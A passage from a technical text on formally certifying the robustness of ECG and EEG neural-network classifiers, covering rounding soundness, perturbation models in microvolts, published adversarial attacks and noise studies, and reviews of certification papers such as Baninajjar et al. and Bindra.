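1. Use directed rounding throughout the certifier: lower limits down, upper limits up. Exact fractions also work if the calculation is small enough. Round the final radius down and certify only perturbations strictly smaller than it.
2. Match the precision and order of operations of the deployed program. If the order can vary, as it can in parallel sums, use an error limit that holds for every order. Murray's limit for the sums in each layer has this property. Check the software's settings too, since some libraries replace extremely small numbers with zero.
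3. Quantise the network before certifying it, and certify the exact weights and rounding rules that the device will use. Merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights beforehand as well, because this also changes the rounding.
4. Have a separate program check the solver's proof. In the earlier branch-and-bound example, the checker only needs to confirm the lower bounds of the two cases in exact arithmetic and make sure that the cases cover the whole square. It can be much simpler than the solver, which makes it easier to verify formally.

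## Choosing the perturbations for ECG and EEG recordings

A certificate for a medical recording is useful only if it covers changes that could really happen to the signal. The norm, the radius and the units determine which changes the certificate covers.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) measures the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin. A healthy beat consists of a small P wave, a tall and narrow QRS complex, and a rounded T wave. Some ECG classifiers label single beats, for example as normal or as premature ventricular contractions. Others label the rhythm over many beats, for example as atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers fire rapidly and irregularly. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's voltage through electrodes on the scalp. Its signals are much weaker, typically tens of microvolts (µV), while a QRS complex is about a millivolt. EEG classifiers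 are commonly used to detect epileptic seizures and to recognise which movement a person is imagining, so that the person can control a computer.

### Attacks on ECG and EEG classifiers

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting atrial fibrillation in single-lead recordings. The network was 88% accurate, and the attack changed its prediction for 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. For recordings with atrial fibrillation, the attack aimed for the label "normal", a mistake that could leave a patient at higher risk of a stroke. The work later appeared in a medical journal as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

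A plain ℓ∞ attack is easy to spot on an ECG. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, moves every sample up or down by the same amount at each step and keeps the total change within ±ε. The perturbation contains abrupt jumps that look like a square wave, which no heart produces. Two specialists shown pairs of original and attacked recordings picked out the attacked one 95% of the time.

Han and colleagues therefore optimised a sequence of numbers between −10 and 10, smoothed it, and added the result to the recording. To smooth the sequence, they averaged the outputs of five moving averages with bell-shaped weights, ranging from 5 to 19 samples wide. The specialists identified only 62% of these attacks, where guessing would give 50%. They also judged that 98.6% of the smoothed examples belonged to the same class as the original, so the attack rarely changed the diagnosis a person would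 make.

Smoothing makes an attack only slightly weaker. In *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2022) tested ensembles, which are groups of networks that predict together, on recordings from the same competition. The table shows the ensembles' accuracy in percent.

| Attack limit ε | Ordinary, plain attack | Ordinary, smoothed attack | Adversarially trained, plain attack | Adversarially trained, smoothed attack |
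|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 84 | 83 | 83 |
| 10 | 72 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 11 | 16 | 58 | 67 |
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 21 |

At ε = 10, the ordinary ensemble does much better than the network that Han and colleagues attacked. One likely reason is that Wiedeman and Wang aimed the attack at only one network in each ensemble. The published version (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) attacks all of them instead. Even the weaker, single-network attack limits what a certifier could prove, because at ε = 50 at most 16% of the recordings can be both correctly classified and robust to smoothed perturbations.

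Networks that classify twelve-lead recordings are vulnerable too. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, found that smoothed attacks lowered a residual network's F1 score from 0.796 to 0.532 on PTB-XL, a large public dataset. The F1 score, which is at most 1, combines the share of a class's predictions that are correct with the share of the class's true members that the network finds. Training on smoothed attacks kept the score at 0.712.

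Xiao Zhang and Dongrui Wu showed in 2019 that small perturbations to EEG recordings fool convolutional networks on several tasks, including recognizing imagined movement. In 2021, Zhang, Wu and colleagues made brain-controlled spelling systems output characters of the attacker's choice.

An attacker needs a way to alter the signal before the classifier receives it. Wiedeman and Wang describe malware that does this to trigger a profitable diagnosis that a clinic can bill to an insurer. Where nobody has such access or motive, the main concern is ordinary noise.

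### Electrode movement, baseline wander and muscle noise

The standard noise samples come from PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* contains half an hour each of three types of noise, recorded from physically active volunteers with the electrodes placed where the heartbeat was not visible:

- Baseline wander is a slow drift of the whole signal, caused for example by breathing.
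- Muscle noise comes from the electrical activity of other muscles.
- Electrode movement causes sudden shifts and bumps. PhysioNet describes it as generally the most troublesome, because it can look like an extra heartbeat and simple filters do not remove it easily.

Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise*, added these samples to 2,678 filtered recordings. Their network had to classify each recording as normal, atrial fibrillation or ST depression (a lowering of the segment after the QRS complex). Its inputs were images made from the ECG signal, either scalograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, or attractor images, which plot the signal against delayed copies of itself. The table gives F1 scores for networks trained only on clean recordings.

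| Noise added to the test recordings | Attractor images | Scalograms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Baseline wander | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Muscle noise | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Electrode movement | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Baseline wander lowers the scores least, but the comparison is slightly uneven. Venton and colleagues multiplied all three types of noise by the same factor to bring the combined noise to a chosen strength, so the types may differ in strength. Attractor images also cancel out baseline wander by design. When the training recordings also contained all three types of noise, the scores on the combined noise rose to 0.65 and 0.77.

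Testing on many noisy recordings is a reasonable way to estimate how often noise causes errors, because noise is not chosen to be the worst-case perturbation.

### From a radius to microvolts

Most programs subtract a mean from the signal and divide the result by a standard deviation s before passing it to the network. Only the division changes the size of a perturbation, so an ℓ∞ radius r in the network's units corresponds to r·s in volts. If s is 0.2 mV, a radius of 0.01 is 2 µV.

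A certified radius of 2 µV is smaller than the resolution of some recorders. PhysioNet's documentation for the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database gives 11 bits over a range of ±5 mV, so one digitisation step is 10 mV / 2,048 ≈ 4.9 µV. Rounding to the nearest step can change a sample by up to 2.4 µV, so a certificate for 2 µV does not cover all rounding errors. Any two different recordings stored with these steps differ by at least 4.9 µV in at least one sample, so the certified ball around a recording contains no other recording that the digitiser could have produced.

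The table compares other sizes on the same scale, assuming that s and the signal's standard deviation are both 0.2 mV. Han and colleagues give no unit for their limit of 10, but Jia and Liao (2025) give it as 10 µV in *SCAR*.

| Change | Voltage | Network's units |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 | 2 µV | 0.01 |
| Largest rounding error in the digitiser | 2.4 µV | 0.012 |
| Limit used by Han and colleagues | 10 µV | 0.05 |
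| Combined noise used by Venton and colleagues, root mean square | 63–112 µV | 0.32–0.56 |
| ST elevation that may indicate a heart attack | About 100 µV | 0.5 |

The noise is several times larger than the attack, yet it lowers the F1 score by at most 0.18, while the attack changes 74% of correct predictions. The experiments used different networks and recordings, but the results suggest that a perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. The last row shows that the radius can also be too large. A network meant to detect heart attacks should change its prediction when the ST segment rises by 100 µV, so certifying it against every change of that size would be a mistake.

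EEG needs its own conversion. With a standard deviation of 20 µV, a radius of 0.01 is only 0.2 µV.

The simple conversion requires a fixed s. If the program calculates s separately for each recording, a perturbation also changes s, and dividing by a standard deviation computed from the input is not a piecewise-linear operation. If each lead has its own fixed s, the same radius corresponds to a different voltage in each lead. A linear filter before the network can also increase the ℓ∞ size of a perturbation, by a factor of up to the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights. Dividing the radius by this sum gives a sound radius for the unfiltered signal.

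For ℓ2, the conversion also depends on the number of samples n. Any perturbation satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n·‖δ‖∞,

so an ℓ2 radius ρ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ρ/√n, and an ℓ∞ radius r guarantees an ℓ2 radius of r. With s = 0.2 mV, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of 100 µV if it affects only one sample. Spread evenly over the window, it allows much less:

| Window | Samples | Change in every sample |
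|---|---|---|
| One beat, one lead | 128 | 8.8 µV |
| Ten seconds at 360 samples a second, one lead | 3,600 | 1.7 µV |
| Ten seconds at 500 samples a second, one lead | 5,000 | 1.4 µV |
| The same, twelve leads | 60,000 | 0.4 µV |

Doubling the sampling rate multiplies the ℓ2 norm of the same waveform by about √2 and leaves its ℓ∞ norm almost unchanged. ℓ2 radii from different datasets are therefore better compared after dividing each by √n, where n is the number of samples in the input. This gives the root-mean-square change per sample.

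### Certifying only plausible perturbations

A norm ball contains many signals that no body or electrode could produce. To leave them out, write the perturbation as

δ = K·u, with ‖u‖ ≤ r,

where K is a fixed matrix and u contains the numbers that an attacker or the noise can vary. If the first layer computes W_1·x + b_1, its value at the perturbed recording is

(W_1·K)·u + (W_1·x + b_1).

This is an affine layer with u as its input, so the network stays piecewise linear in u and every method from the earlier sections still applies. For example, in the formulas for d_B and d_D, each slope v becomes Kᵀv, and the distance becomes the size of u. The attack of Han and colleagues has this form, with K as the smoothing matrix and an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on u.

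Whether smoothing enlarges the radius depends on the network's slopes. Suppose the two inputs of the running example are consecutive samples, and K replaces each value by three quarters of itself plus one quarter of its neighbour. At (1, 1) the slope is (3, 4), and Kᵀ turns it into (3.25, 3.75). Both have an ℓ1 norm of 7, so the ℓ∞ radius is still 1/7. If the slope were (3, −4), Kᵀ would turn it into (1.25, −2.25), halving the norm and doubling the distance to the decision boundary. Smoothing therefore weakens attacks that push neighbouring samples in opposite directions, but not those that push them in the same direction. Wiedeman and Wang found only a small difference between plain and smoothed attacks, which suggests that ECG networks have many weaknesses to the second kind of attack.

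Baseline wander lies mostly below about 0.5 Hz, so for a ten-second window the columns of K could be a constant and the sine and cosine waves at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 Hz. This gives u 11 entries instead of 5,000. Computing the slopes takes 12 forward passes instead of 5,001, and halving the range of every entry produces 2,048 boxes instead of 2^5000, so splitting the input set becomes practical.

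If each wave can have an amplitude of up to 100 µV, the waves can add up to a drift of several hundred microvolts, which is too large for any useful ℓ∞ ball to include. Robustness within a plain ℓ∞ radius of 2 µV guarantees safety only for wave amplitudes up to about 0.25 µV.

Restricting the perturbations can also tighten the bounds. In the running example at (0, 0), suppose both samples shift by the same amount u, the simplest form of wander. Fast-Lin then certifies every shift below 6/7, which is the exact radius, whereas it certified only 0.8 for the full square. The bound for the square was looser because of the corner (−0.8, 0.8), where the samples move in opposite directions, and the restricted set excludes that corner. If the samples can only move by equal amounts in opposite directions, h2 never activates and the prediction never changes.

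Real wander is not an exact sum of 11 waves, so the certificate needs an allowance for the remainder. Adding a separate small change to each sample, δ = K·u + e with |e_i| ≤ 0.012, would cover the rounding error of the MIT-BIH digitiser, though it brings back one variable per sample. Fitting the waves to ten-second pieces of wander from the noise recordings and measuring the remainder can help set the size of this allowance. Electrode movement is harder to describe this way because its jumps can start at any time, so K would need many more columns.

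If a linear filter removes wander before the signal reaches the network, K should describe the wander before filtering, and the certifier should include the filter as another linear layer. A good filter removes almost all of the wander, which increases the certified amplitude. This approach does not work for scalograms because they use the moduli of complex numbers, and the modulus is not piecewise linear.

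*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) replaces the matrix K with a trained network. An encoder compresses the ECG into a short list of numbers, the attack changes those numbers, and a decoder turns them back into a signal. The paper's stated reason is that direct changes to the ECG often look physiologically implausible. If the decoder is piecewise linear, the earlier methods can certify the decoder and classifier together, but the certificate covers only signals that the decoder can produce.

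### Time shifts, lead swaps and changes of heart rate

Some changes to a recording barely matter to a doctor but are large in any norm. Suppose a QRS complex rises by 1 mV in 30 milliseconds. At 360 samples a second, shifting the recording by one sample changes the values on this slope by about 93 µV, 46 times the 2 µV radius. A ball large enough to include the shifted recording would also include many signals with a different diagnosis.

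Shifts between channels occur in real data. PhysioNet reports that some of the tape recorders used for the MIT-BIH database introduced up to 40 milliseconds of skew between the two channels, or about 14 samples. Checking every whole-sample shift of up to 14 in either direction takes only 29 forward passes. For the shifts in between, let x_k be the recording with one channel shifted by k samples. Linear interpolation gives

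x_k + t·(x_(k+1) − x_k), with t between 0 and 1.

This perturbation again has the form K·u, where K is a single column that depends on the recording and u is a single variable t. An exact solver only has to search a line segment, and 28 segments cover the whole range.

In record 114 of the MIT-BIH database, the two signals are reversed, which PhysioNet notes occasionally happens in clinical practice. A lead swap like this produces only one alternative input, so one forward pass shows whether it changes the prediction. If it does not, a certificate around the swapped recording covers the swap combined with noise.

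Changes in heart rate are harder to handle. Increasing the rate from 60 to 61 beats a minute moves a beat at the end of a ten-second window by about 160 milliseconds, so the old and new QRS complexes no longer overlap. The recordings then differ by as much as the height of the QRS complex, about 1 mV, or 5 in the network's units. Stretching the whole recording by a variable factor and interpolating between samples gives a piecewise-linear path with one variable, though with many thousands of pieces. This only approximates a real change in rate, because when a heart speeds up, the pause between beats shortens much more than the QRS complex does. A large enough change in rate can also change the correct label, for example from a normal rhythm to tachycardia, so the certified range has to stop before that point.

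## What has been certified for ECG and EEG classifiers

In 2019, Han and colleagues suggested certifying ECG networks with mathematical proofs, as others had proposed for aviation. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, certified small networks that detect abnormal heartbeats and epileptic seizures, after simplifying them to make the proofs easier. Two other studies use Lipschitz constants, but their main results are not certificates. Migus reports predicted radii for heartbeats, and Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, tested an ECG network with attacks. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) describes EEG classifiers that passed a robustness check even though attacks changed their predictions, but passing that check does not prove that any prediction is safe.

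### Making a trained network easier to certify

Baninajjar and colleagues start with an ordinary trained network and look for a sparser one, in which more of the weights and biases are zero. They work from the first layer to the last. In each layer, they minimise the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases, subject to conditions at every recording in a validation set:

- Every ReLU in this layer and the later ones keeps its on or off state.
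- Each output of the layer stays within a chosen tolerance of its old value.
- The network still predicts the correct class, with a fixed minimum margin if the user wants one.

Counting the non-zero weights would make the problem non-convex, so the sum of their absolute values replaces the count. Fixing the ReLU states makes every condition linear, and each layer then requires one linear program. The whole process took 40 to 618 seconds on digit classifiers with two to eight hidden layers.

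A smaller sum also narrows the ranges a certifier works with, because a first-layer neuron's range over an ℓ∞ ball is proportional to the ℓ1 norm of its weights.

The conditions apply only at the validation recordings, so they do not guarantee a larger radius anywhere. In the running example, suppose the validation set consists of (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the tolerance is zero. One optimal solution replaces h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with ReLU(x1) and leaves everything else unchanged. The margins at the two inputs are still 2 and −1, but the exact ℓ∞ radius falls from 6/7 to 2/3 at (0, 0) and rises from 1/7 to 1/3 at (1, 1).

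A test with Marabou, an exact SMT-based solver, suggests that the optimisation usually makes trained networks more robust. The test used 200 images and a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. For each image and each of the nine rival classes, Marabou had 600 seconds to decide whether a perturbation could produce that class. Of these 1,800 cases, it proved 41 safe for the original network and 1,237 for the sparser one. In 269 cases, it found the original unsafe and the sparser network safe, so the optimisation had made the network more robust as well as easier to certify. It found no case where the original was safe and the sparser network unsafe, though it could only have found one among the 41 cases it proved safe for the original.

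### Results on heartbeats and seizures

In both medical experiments, Baninajjar and colleagues trained a separate small convolutional network for each patient. The ECG networks classify heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database as normal or arrhythmic. The EEG networks use signals from two pairs of electrodes to detect seizures in CHB-MIT, a public collection of scalp recordings from 23 people with epilepsy.

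| | Arrhythmias (MIT-BIH) | Seizures (CHB-MIT) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, one per patient | 14 | 23 |
| Input values | 320 | 2,048 |
| Hidden layers | One convolutional, one dense | Two convolutional with max-pooling, one dense |
| Test samples per patient, on average | About 120 | About 50 |
| Largest ℓ∞ radius tested | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the original networks | 91.5% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy of the sparser networks | 92.0% | 82.5% |
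| Gain in certified samples with ERAN | Up to 34 times | Up to 9 times |
| Gain in certified samples with SafeDeep | Up to 30 times | Up to 24 times |

ERAN uses the DeepPoly linear bounds, and SafeDeep refines a convex relaxation step by step.

Baninajjar and colleagues report the gains as ratios and show the certified shares only as curves. A certified share cannot exceed the network's accuracy, so a 34-fold gain means ERAN had certified at most 2.7% of heartbeats for the original networks at that radius. For seizures, SafeDeep's 24-fold gain means the original share was at most 3.4%. These ratios are largest where the original network has almost no certificates left. In the digit experiments, the largest gain, 76-fold, came from a network whose certified images rose from 1 to 76 out of 200.

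Accuracy held up for heartbeats but fell by 3.2 points for seizures. A likely reason is the small EEG validation sets, which contain about 50 samples per patient on average and as few as 9, compared with about 120 heartbeats. With fewer validation samples, the optimisation can change the network's behaviour more on other inputs. Baninajjar and colleagues saw a similar effect on a large digit network with 200 validation images, where loosening the tolerance lowered accuracy from above 90% to 80%.

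Setting the smallest weights to zero worked less well. On the seizure data, this method kept accuracy at 84.1%, but the optimised networks had up to 19 times as many certified samples. When it removed as many weights as the optimisation did, its accuracy fell to 68.4%.

The radii cannot be converted to microvolts because the paper does not state how the researchers scaled the recordings. If they divided the ECG by a standard deviation of 0.2 mV and the EEG by one of 20 µV, as in the previous section's examples, the largest radii would be 40 µV for the ECG and 0.2 µV for the EEG. The ECG radius would be four times the limit that Han and colleagues set for their attack, while the EEG radius would cover only very small perturbations. If the heartbeats were in millivolts, the largest ECG radius of 0.2 would be 200 µV, twice the ST elevation that may indicate a heart attack. The fewest samples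 have a certificate at these radii, which are the largest tested.

### Carrying a certificate from one network to another

A wearable device often runs a compact version of a medical network, such as a pruned or quantised copy, or a distilled network trained to imitate the original. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, ask whether one network is correct wherever another is. They put both networks into one linear program with a shared input and relax the ReLUs with linear inequalities. They then minimise the first network's margin minus the second's over an ℓ∞ ball. If the minimum is positive, the first network predicts the correct class at every point in the ball where the second does, even if neither network is robust.

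This is the earlier condition for a surrogate, with an error term of zero. Any radius certified for the second network also holds for the first, as long as it is no larger than the ball's radius. In the running example, x1 + x2 − 1 never exceeds x1 in the ℓ∞ square of radius 1 around (0, 0), so the original network's margin is at least as large as the sparser network's, and the radius of 2/3 certified for the sparser network also holds for the original.

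Bounding both networks in one program with a shared input gives much tighter bounds than bounding each network separately. For quantised digit networks at a radius of 0.001, this reduced the average range of possible differences between the two margins from 1.00 to 0.013.

The tests on medical recordings used radii up to 0.4 for heartbeats (ECG) and 0.002 for seizures (EEG). When the copy of a network was simply pruned or quantised, proofs that the original was right wherever the copy was right succeeded more often than proofs of the reverse. A certificate therefore carries over from the copy to the original more often than from the original to the copy, which is little help to someone who wants to put the copy in a device. Distilled ECG networks showed the opposite pattern. Proofs became rarer as the radius grew, either because the networks really differed more or because the relaxation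 became looser.

### An ECG network tested by attacks

The classifier of Chen and colleagues ends in an ℓ∞-distance network. Each neuron in this network takes a list of features z and computes ‖z − w‖∞ + b, the largest absolute difference between a feature and its weight, plus a constant. If no feature changes by more than r, the neuron's output changes by at most r, and the same bound holds through any number of such layers. The certified ℓ∞ radius would then be half the margin, or 0.5 for a margin of 1.

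But this radius applies to the features, not to the ECG. Ordinary residual layers compute the features, and the method does not limit how much they magnify a perturbation. If they could magnify it up to eightfold, the certified radius for the ECG would shrink to 0.5/8 ≈ 0.06.

In general, no finite limit exists for this design. One component multiplies the features by weights that depend on the class predicted by an auxiliary classifier, so the features can jump when a tiny perturbation changes that prediction. The network is also not piecewise linear, because its residual layers use group normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation computed from the input.

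The main scores are 91.03% on MIT-BIH heartbeats in five classes and 83.01% on CPSC2018, which has 6,400 twelve-lead recordings in nine classes. Each score is the accuracy on unperturbed recordings multiplied by the average accuracy over a range of ℓ∞ attack sizes, up to 0.3 for MIT-BIH and 0.1 for CPSC2018. Neither factor can exceed 1, so each is at least as large as the score. The network therefore resists projected gradient descent well on average, but its accuracy at the largest attack size could be much lower than the average, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

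The attack sizes for CPSC2018 can be converted to voltages because Chen and colleagues divided each lead by its maximum. A size of 0.1 is a tenth of the lead's tallest peak, or 100 µV if that peak is 1 mV.

### An EEG check that ignored the margin

Bindra trained EEGNet, a compact convolutional network with 2,484 parameters, to recognise which of four movements a person was imagining. The recordings come from nine people in a public dataset, BCI Competition IV 2a. Bindra trained a separate network for each person on one session and tested it on another.

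For each network, Bindra multiplied bounds on the layers' norms to get a Lipschitz constant L, then checked whether a perturbation of size ε moved the vector of class scores by more than L·ε. In a separate test, Bindra counted a correct prediction as safe only if its margin exceeded about √2·L·ε, the condition derived earlier for Lipschitz certificates.

| ε | Accuracy under attack | Networks that passed the movement check | Predictions certified by the margin test |
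|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4% | – | – |
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 9 of 9 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 48.5% | 9 of 9 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | 9 of 9 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 17.2% | 9 of 9 | 0% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9 of 9 | 0% |

If L is a valid Lipschitz constant, the movement check passes at every ε even if predictions change, so the check can only expose a mistake in L. The margin test could have certified predictions, but L was so large that the test certified none. The loss of 25.7 percentage points at ε = 0.25 therefore violates no certified radius.

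Bindra calls the result "a gap, not a contradiction" and acknowledges that a product of layer norms is a loose bound. The paper sensibly recommends reporting certificates together with margin checks and attacks. Its abstract makes stronger claims, describing formal robustness certificates that pass while accuracy collapses and calling the gap independent of architecture. The evidence for independence comes from attacks on two older decoding methods that Bindra did not treat as certified, so it shows only that the attack works on them too.

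The paper measures its random perturbations in ℓ2 but does not state the norm of the attack behind the accuracy figures, which makes them harder to interpret. For EEG standardised from a standard deviation of 20 µV, ε = 0.25 in ℓ∞ would allow every sample to change by 5 µV. In ℓ2, the same ε spread evenly over 20,000 values would allow a change of only about 0.035 µV in each.

The paper also does not name the activation in its EEGNet, so it is unclear whether the network is piecewise linear. The Lipschitz bound holds for both ReLU and ELU, because neither has a slope above 1. Bindra proposes local Lipschitz constants as the next step. Because the network is so small, the linear bounds from earlier sections would also be worth trying.

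Bindra also tested changes that fall outside a small norm ball. Channel dropout, which imitates failed electrodes, lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 43.8% at a severity of 0.1. Shifting the signal by 32 samples lowered it only to 57.7%. As with lead swaps, one forward pass per channel is enough to check robustness to losing any single channel.

### Randomised smoothing on other sensor data

Randomised smoothing needs only a network's predictions, so it could certify a smoothed version of EEGNet or of Chen and colleagues' network, whatever layers they use. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied randomised smoothing to six time-series datasets, none of them ECG or EEG.

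The method trains one network on noisy recordings with a random 10% of the samples set to zero. To classify a noisy copy of a recording, it averages the network's scores over five fixed patterns of missing samples. Averaging makes the scores vary less from one noisy copy to the next, so more copies are assigned to the winning class and the certified radius grows.

The CricketX dataset contains movement recordings in 12 classes, each recording 300 samples long. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, the method raised a convolutional network's average certified ℓ2 radius from 0.81 to 0.86 and its accuracy from 83.1% to 84.4%. Five separately trained networks did about equally well but took almost five times as long to train.

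A radius of 0.86 spread evenly over 300 samples is a change of 0.05 per sample. A ten-second ECG lead has 5,000 samples, so the same radius would allow a change of 0.012 per sample. If the signal has a standard deviation of 0.2 mV, that is 2.4 µV, about the largest rounding error of the MIT-BIH digitiser.

Average radii can be misleading when accuracy is low. On simulated curves in six classes, with noise of standard deviation 1.6, the method raised the average radius from 1.18 to 1.47 while accuracy fell from 98.7% to 45.0%.

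Another dataset, ChlorineConcentration, has sensor readings in three classes. At the same noise level, every network that Dong and colleagues tested was about 54% to 55% accurate, yet the average certified radius reached 3.75, close to the limit of about 4 for a unanimous vote. One explanation is that these classifiers assigned nearly every recording to the most common class. Similarly, a classifier that labels every heartbeat normal has an infinite certified radius, and it is 90% accurate if 90% of the beats are normal.

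### New patients and rare classes

Baninajjar and colleagues tested each network on the patient whose data trained it. Bindra did too, but used a separate session for testing. Neither result measures the share of a new patient's recordings that a certifier could prove safe. Measuring that requires a patient-wise split, which puts all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set.

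Networks do pick up features specific to individual people. In another of Bindra's experiments, a network learned to recognise emotions from EEG features. A simple classifier could use the network's internal values to tell which of 15 people a recording came from with 48.1% accuracy, compared with 6.7% by chance, even though the test recordings came from a different session. A certificate from ERAN or SafeDeep is valid whoever the recording comes from, but recordings from new patients could receive certificates less often.

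Rare classes raise a similar problem, because Baninajjar and colleagues do not break their certified shares down by class. Suppose a patient's test set contains 110 normal beats and 10 premature ventricular contractions. If 100 of the normal beats and none of the contractions are certified, the certified accuracy is still 83%. The optimisation could also favour the common class, because rare beats contribute few of the conditions that the sparser network must meet.

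Chen and colleagues up-sampled the rare classes in both the training and test data from MIT-BIH. Their score therefore gives rare beats more weight but no longer measures performance on a natural mix of beats. Up-sampling also adds no new patients or independent recordings.

Reporting certified accuracy separately for each class would help. For seizures, it is the share that the network detects under every perturbation within the radius. For other recordings, it is the share on which the network raises no alarm under any such perturbation. The number of test recordings in each class also matters. If a certifier certifies the detection of all 10 seizures in a test set, the 95% confidence interval for the true share still extends down to 69%, even if the seizures are independent.
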